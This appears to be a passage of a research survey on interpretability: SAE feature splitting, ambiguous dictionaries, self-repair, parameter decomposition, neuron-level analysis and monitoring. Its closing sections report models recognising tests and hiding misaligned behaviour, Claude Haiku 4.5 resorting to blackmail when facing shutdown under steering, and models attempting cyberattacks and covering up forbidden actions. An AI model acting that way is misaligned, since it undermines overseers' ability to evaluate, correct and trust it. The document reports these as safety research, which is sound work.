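In the middle SAE, words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" mostly activated a separate latent for each prefix. The direction of the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In the largest SAE, a general "a" latent was again active on nearly all these words, alongside separate latents for the longer prefixes.

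The general latent returned in the largest SAE, but that SAE also had four times as many active latents, so size alone does not explain the return. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller SAEs too, the dip at the middle sizes disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents. However, Shi and colleagues cite synthetic experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which latents mixed features when too many were active as well as when too few were.

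### How far the two results conflict

The percentages from the two studies are hard to compare directly.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 (main experiments) | final output of two embedding models |
| Dimensions | 768 | 3,072 and 4,096 |
| Latents | 768 to 98,304 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Sparsity method | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 on average | 32 to 128, more in larger SAEs |
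| Matching | nearest latent | one-to-one |
| Latents counted | those in the larger SAE that resemble one in the smaller | those in the smaller SAE that recur in every larger one |

The two ways of counting could give very different results even on the same SAEs. If a dictionary of 4,096 latents reappears in full inside one of 131,072, all of the smaller dictionary's latents have recurred, but they make up only 3% of the larger one. Peng and colleagues found roughly 2,900 persistent latents, but we can infer little from these about the other 128,000 in their largest SAEs.

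Both accounts also imply that small dictionaries are incomplete. The recovery principle predicts the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found, since a larger dictionary should add atoms that did not fit in a smaller one.

Researchers disagree about which latents are compounds. Leask and colleagues describe latents in large SAEs as combinations of latents from smaller ones. Peng and colleagues instead describe latents in small SAEs as combinations of latents from larger ones. For example, they found that one latent in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and described it as a mixture of separate latents from their largest SAE.

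Similarity between directions is symmetric, so it cannot show whether one latent is part of another. If "scientist" in a small dictionary overlaps with "Einstein" in a large one, "scientist" could be part of "Einstein" or an average over Einstein and other scientists. Peng and colleagues also used their largest SAE as a stand-in for the true atoms, which assumes that its latents are indivisible. Their better evidence, which does not depend on this assumption, is that the general "a" latent was active again on nearly all the right words.

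The number of active latents could explain much of the difference. Leask and colleagues' SAEs had about 40 active latents at nearly every size, so their larger dictionaries had many more entries but almost no more room to activate general and specific latents together. Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts compounds under these conditions. Researchers could check this explanation by training large SAEs on GPT-2 with more active latents and repeating the meta-SAE analysis. If the theory is right, the latents should share fewer parts. Peng and colleagues have tested the theory only on final embeddings, and they suggest testing it on residual streams next.

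## Finding the units that the network itself uses

A later layer receives the activation vector x, not a list of latents, and each of its neurons computes an inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with its own weights w. The directions of these weights can differ from the directions that describe x most concisely, so even a stable dictionary with thousands of clear latents may not contain the quantities that the network uses.

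Suppose a layer stores three features along f1, f2 and f3, usually with only one active at a time. A dictionary of these three vectors then reconstructs the data exactly, with very sparse codes. But a neuron in the next layer could have the weights (1, 0), a direction 30 degrees away from the nearest of the three. This neuron computes 0.866·(a3 − a2), a scaled difference between the activations of f3 and f2. We can't discover this from the activation vectors alone, just as we can't discover from them that later layers treat cats and dogs as a single feature for pets.

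The word "feature" makes this problem easy to miss. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that the word can mean either a property of the input or an intermediate quantity in a computation, and that these need not be the same.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Interpretability researchers have debated a hypothetical language model whose later layers use two sets of directions at once. One set has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, and all of these lie in the space spanned by the other set, which has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits (groups of weights that carry out a particular computation) read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, and one of these might link furry animals to allergies. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and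 economies.

If the attribute directions are perpendicular, the elephant direction is a weighted sum of all 50, with weights of around 1/√50, or 0.14, some positive and some negative. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation vector has two complete descriptions:

- the elephant direction with strength 1
- the 50 attribute directions with strengths of about 0.14 each

The elephant direction accounts for the whole activation vector, and so do the directions for its attributes combined, so adding them all gives twice the vector. A dictionary could contain all 1,050 directions and halve every strength to correct the sum. But the elephant would then have a strength of 0.5 and each attribute about 0.07, while the model's own circuits read 1 and 0.14. No dictionary whose parts add up to the activation vector can return both sets of strengths.

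Training for sparsity would strongly favor using the animals as units, because the L1 penalty is λ for animals and about 7λ for attributes. Facts about elephants are then easy to trace, but the circuit that reads size depends on 1,000 latents, each with a small weight. Only the animals mentioned in a given input contribute, but a general description of the circuit has to include all of them. Using the attributes as units makes the size circuit simple, but every fact about elephants then has 50 connections.

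Describing this model only by attributes would hide the circuits that look up facts, which is a reason to treat the animals as units too. One objection is that the model cannot represent an elephant apart from an elephant's usual attributes, so the attributes are basic and the animals are just common combinations of them, like the colored shapes in Leask and colleagues' example. But even if attributes describe the model completely, that description may not be understandable, just as a neuron-by-neuron description of any network is complete but not necessarily understandable.

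The objection also no longer applies if we change the example by giving each animal a label, a random direction in 50 further dimensions that distinguishes it from anything else with the same attributes. A circuit could then read the label, an attribute, or the sum of the label and all the attributes, and a dictionary that simplifies one kind of circuit complicates another.

Nobody has measured how common such arrangements are. They are plausible because a large model contains many circuits, and training doesn't require them all to use the same directions. But sharing directions may save enough capacity for training to favor it.

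### Similar latents that do different things

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a milder example of the same difficulty in a real model. Two latents both respond to the word "green" and promote related words. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a model's feedforward layers instead of reconstructing activations. Both were active when the model read a question about the color of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

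The two latents differed in what they connected to. The first fed into latents for naming colors, including one that promotes saying "green", while the second fed mostly into latents for hexadecimal color codes. Suppressing the second latent changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see how much the connections help in general, researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. In each group, only one latent would change the model's answer to a given prompt if suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the latents in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

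| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, so this does not mean that such descriptions are generally useless. Predictions were poor even with the connections, and intervening on the model was the only reliable way to tell the latents apart.

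### Removing one of two copies

Interventions have a problem of their own when a network is redundant. Suppose two neurons, c1 and c2, both carry the same quantity, with a value of 1, and a third neuron e carries something minor, also with a value of 1. The output is

min(1, c1 + c2) + 0.2·e

A later layer can compute the first term with two ReLUs, as ReLU(c1 + c2) − ReLU(c1 + c2 − 1).

| Neurons removed | Output | Change |
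|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | |
| c1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| c2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| c1 and c2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| e | 1.0 | −0.2 |

A researcher who removes one neuron at a time would conclude that only e matters, although c1 and c2 together contribute five times as much to the output as e does. Gradient-based methods, which measure the effect of a tiny change, give the same wrong answer because the first term stays at 1 when c1 or c2 falls slightly.

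Removing the neurons in combination solves the problem here. Averaging the effect of removing c1 over cases where c2 is present or absent gives c1 a score of 0.5. This quickly becomes impractical in a larger network, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents has millions of pairs, and a quantity could have more than two copies.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified a few attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. Removing them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over.

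In a 2023 paper, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed whole attention layers and found that a later layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial repair after removing single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The amount of recovery varied greatly between inputs.

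Part of the recovery came from rescaling rather than from backup copies. Before producing an output, a language model rescales its activation vector to a standard size. Suppose the vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. After rescaling to length 1, the longer part has length 0.8. If a researcher removes the shorter part, rescaling increases the longer one by 25%, to length 1. If the longer part also favors the right answer, the model seems to have repaired itself. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

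Steering has the same difficulty. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports cancellation of added vectors, so a weak response may mean that later layers suppressed the change.

A small effect may thus mean that the unit has a copy, that later layers compensate, or that the unit belongs to a circuit this prompt doesn't need, as with the hexadecimal latent. Large effects need care too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty, as for any statistical estimate.

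### Splitting weights instead of activations

The weights of later layers are a natural place to look for what those layers read. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components that each carry out one mechanism. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue could be spread over many neurons and several layers, but removing them should change the output only for inputs that require that fact.

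Written as one long list, the weights θ are the sum of C components P1 to PC, each as long as θ itself. APD trains the components with three losses:

1. Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ and P1 + … + PC. It makes the components add up to the original weights.
2. Minimality applies to each input. APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only the most important ones, and runs the network with their sum as its weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
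3. Simplicity penalizes active components that do too many things at once. A weight matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction, and higher ranks involve more. Since rank is hard to optimize directly, APD adds up the singular values of each matrix, raised to a power between 0 and 1.

In the animal example, the circuit for elephant facts has weights that read the elephant direction, and the allergy circuit has weights that read furriness. Both can be components because the components have to add up to the weights, not to the activation vector. On a given input, the elephant component reads a strength of 1 and the furriness component reads 0.14, without dividing the vector between them.

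Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, APD found one component for each feature. In a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, APD found one component for each function. It did the same when the functions were spread over two or more layers.

The second result is less conclusive than it first appeared, because Bhagat and colleagues later traced this network's low loss to mixed inputs. The experimenters knew which functions they wanted the network to compute, but not exactly how it was producing its outputs.

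APD also takes a lot of memory and computation. Every component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a model with a billion weights would take 10 trillion numbers. Braun and colleagues list the amount of computation and the sensitivity to training settings among the main problems to solve. A successor from 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. It also replaces the gradient estimates with learned predictions of which pieces matter for an input, and checks these predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. It was more robust than APD and recovered the known mechanisms more accurately, but the networks in that paper were only slightly larger than those APD could handle.

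Parameter decomposition leaves some of the ambiguity in place. The identity matrix that passes two numbers on unchanged is the sum of two rank-one matrices along any pair of perpendicular directions, and also of three along f1, f2 and f3, each multiplied by 2/3. All of these decompositions are perfectly faithful, so the choice among them has to depend on minimality and simplicity, much as the choice among codes for an activation vector depends on sparsity. That choice can be based only on the training data, and if two mechanisms are always needed together, no input will separate them.

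Redundancy causes problems here too. In the example with two copies, a component that contains only c1 is enough to reproduce the output, and so is one that contains only c2. Which one a training run finds could depend on its starting point. Braun and colleagues sometimes also require the active components to reproduce activations inside the network, which would rule out both of these single-copy components. Their original method also judges importance by gradients, which are zero for both copies in this example.

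Still, the weights are a better-defined target than activations, since a network has only one set of weights and the components must add up to it. Evidence is lacking on how closely separate runs agree for large networks whose mechanisms are unknown.

### Going back to neurons

Another option is to use the units that a network already has. In a feedforward layer, the nonlinearity applies to each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from arbitrary directions. Each neuron then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the output vectors form an overcomplete set. The coefficients don't have to be inferred, because they are the activations that the network already computes.

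Researchers usually avoid treating individual neurons as the network's units because neurons are polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for this. He was among the first to describe a car feature spread over unrelated dog neurons in Inception v1. He now thinks that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the car there. He attributes the confusing neurons in the late layers to the network's architecture, and thinks weak tools added to the confusion. In a network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

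Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata explains most of the apparent extra meanings as growth from an original one. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" began responding to "diy" during training, and then to "do it yourself".

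If this is right, a shortage of neurons makes each one more general instead of giving it unrelated meanings. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, and a larger one might have separate neurons for different kinds of car. That would considerably weaken the case for superposition in feedforward layers. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

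The finding would also leave part of the problem unsolved. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so it can still hold more features than it has dimensions. A neuron with a clear meaning can also have copies, or store only a small part of a fact spread across hundreds of neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. Results from the neurons also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model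 forget hazardous knowledge hide it instead of removing it.

### What the ambiguity costs in practice

Steering means adding a direction to the activation vector to change a model's behavior. If feature directions overlap, this also affects other features. Moving the vector 10 units along one direction changes the reading of any feature with an overlap of 0.15 by 1.5, which is enough to make that feature look active if its normal strength is 1. Switching a latent off can have too little effect when other latents carry part of its meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, suppressing the main latent for words that start with S would have little effect on "short", because the separate latent for "short" supplies the first-letter information.

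Circuit analysis traces connections between latents, so changing the dictionary changes the explanation. In the animal example, the size circuit has one input or 1,000 depending on the dictionary, although the network is the same. Reconstruction errors add to the uncertainty. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best SAE reconstructions of the time worsened a language model's text prediction to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have improved since then, so the figure is out of date. But as he also noted, tracing a circuit usually takes dictionaries at several layers, and their errors can still accumulate.

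Such errors are easy to underestimate because many papers report the loss on a linear scale. As Bushnaq notes, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A model could lack half of its features while its loss rises by only a fraction of a unit.

The most ambitious use of a dictionary would be to list every feature of a model and confirm that none represents anything dangerous, such as a plan to deceive users. This requires far more of the dictionary than steering does. A dictionary can miss a rare feature with little effect on reconstruction error. Even if the error is zero, a neuron may depend on a direction that isn't on the list, as the neuron with weights (1, 0) does. In that example, f1, f2 and f3 describe every activation vector exactly, but someone who examined only those three would never learn about the quantity the neuron uses.

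A dangerous behavior might also have no feature of its own and arise instead from several ordinary features that each look harmless on the list. Ruling this out would require understanding how the features interact, which is difficult even in tiny networks. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest model the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, the center could not fully explain the next largest model it studied in depth, which has 432. Its standard is demanding, and other groups have explained how larger networks perform tasks such as modular addition, but language models have billions of parameters.

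### Predicting and controlling behavior anyway

Many practical questions do not depend on having the right decomposition. Suppose a monitor computes ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a direction that indicates deception. If a dictionary rebuilds x exactly, the monitor's reading is

⟨w, x⟩ = a1·⟨w, v1⟩ + … + aM·⟨w, vM⟩

This sum is the same for every code that reconstructs x. For example, f1 has the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and a monitor gets the same result from either. Researchers can therefore test a direction by how well it predicts behavior on new inputs, without deciding which features are true.

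Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, based a new strategy on this kind of testing. Their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward problems that matter directly for safety, where progress can be measured. Their motivating example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic steered it to suppress this awareness, some of the misaligned behavior returned. The auditors needed only a steering direction that worked, whether or not it belonged to a complete list of the model's directions.

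Anthropic used later connections in a similar way to choose among several latents related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the situation as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one latent made it resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. Only that latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of describing it.

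Tools that read concepts directly don't need a sparse code. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes in an intermediate activation vector affect the model's later processing, averages this effect over many positions in text, and uses the average to identify which concepts the vector represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activation vectors, computing a separate average for each group, and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readings. The new version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Like any linear readout, it can detect overlapping concepts at the same time, as the animal example requires, because the readings don't have to add up to the vector. Averaging can still hide a concept that matters only in unusual contexts.

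These successes are good evidence that an imperfect set of units can support monitoring and control. But they concern only particular questions that someone thought to ask, so they cannot rule out other dangerous behavior in a model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in a similar way. For years, it mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team's focus had shifted substantially over the past year toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models work at other levels of abstraction.

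Researchers look for these units largely for practical reasons. Models have attempted cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

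Lindsey reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that do this, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
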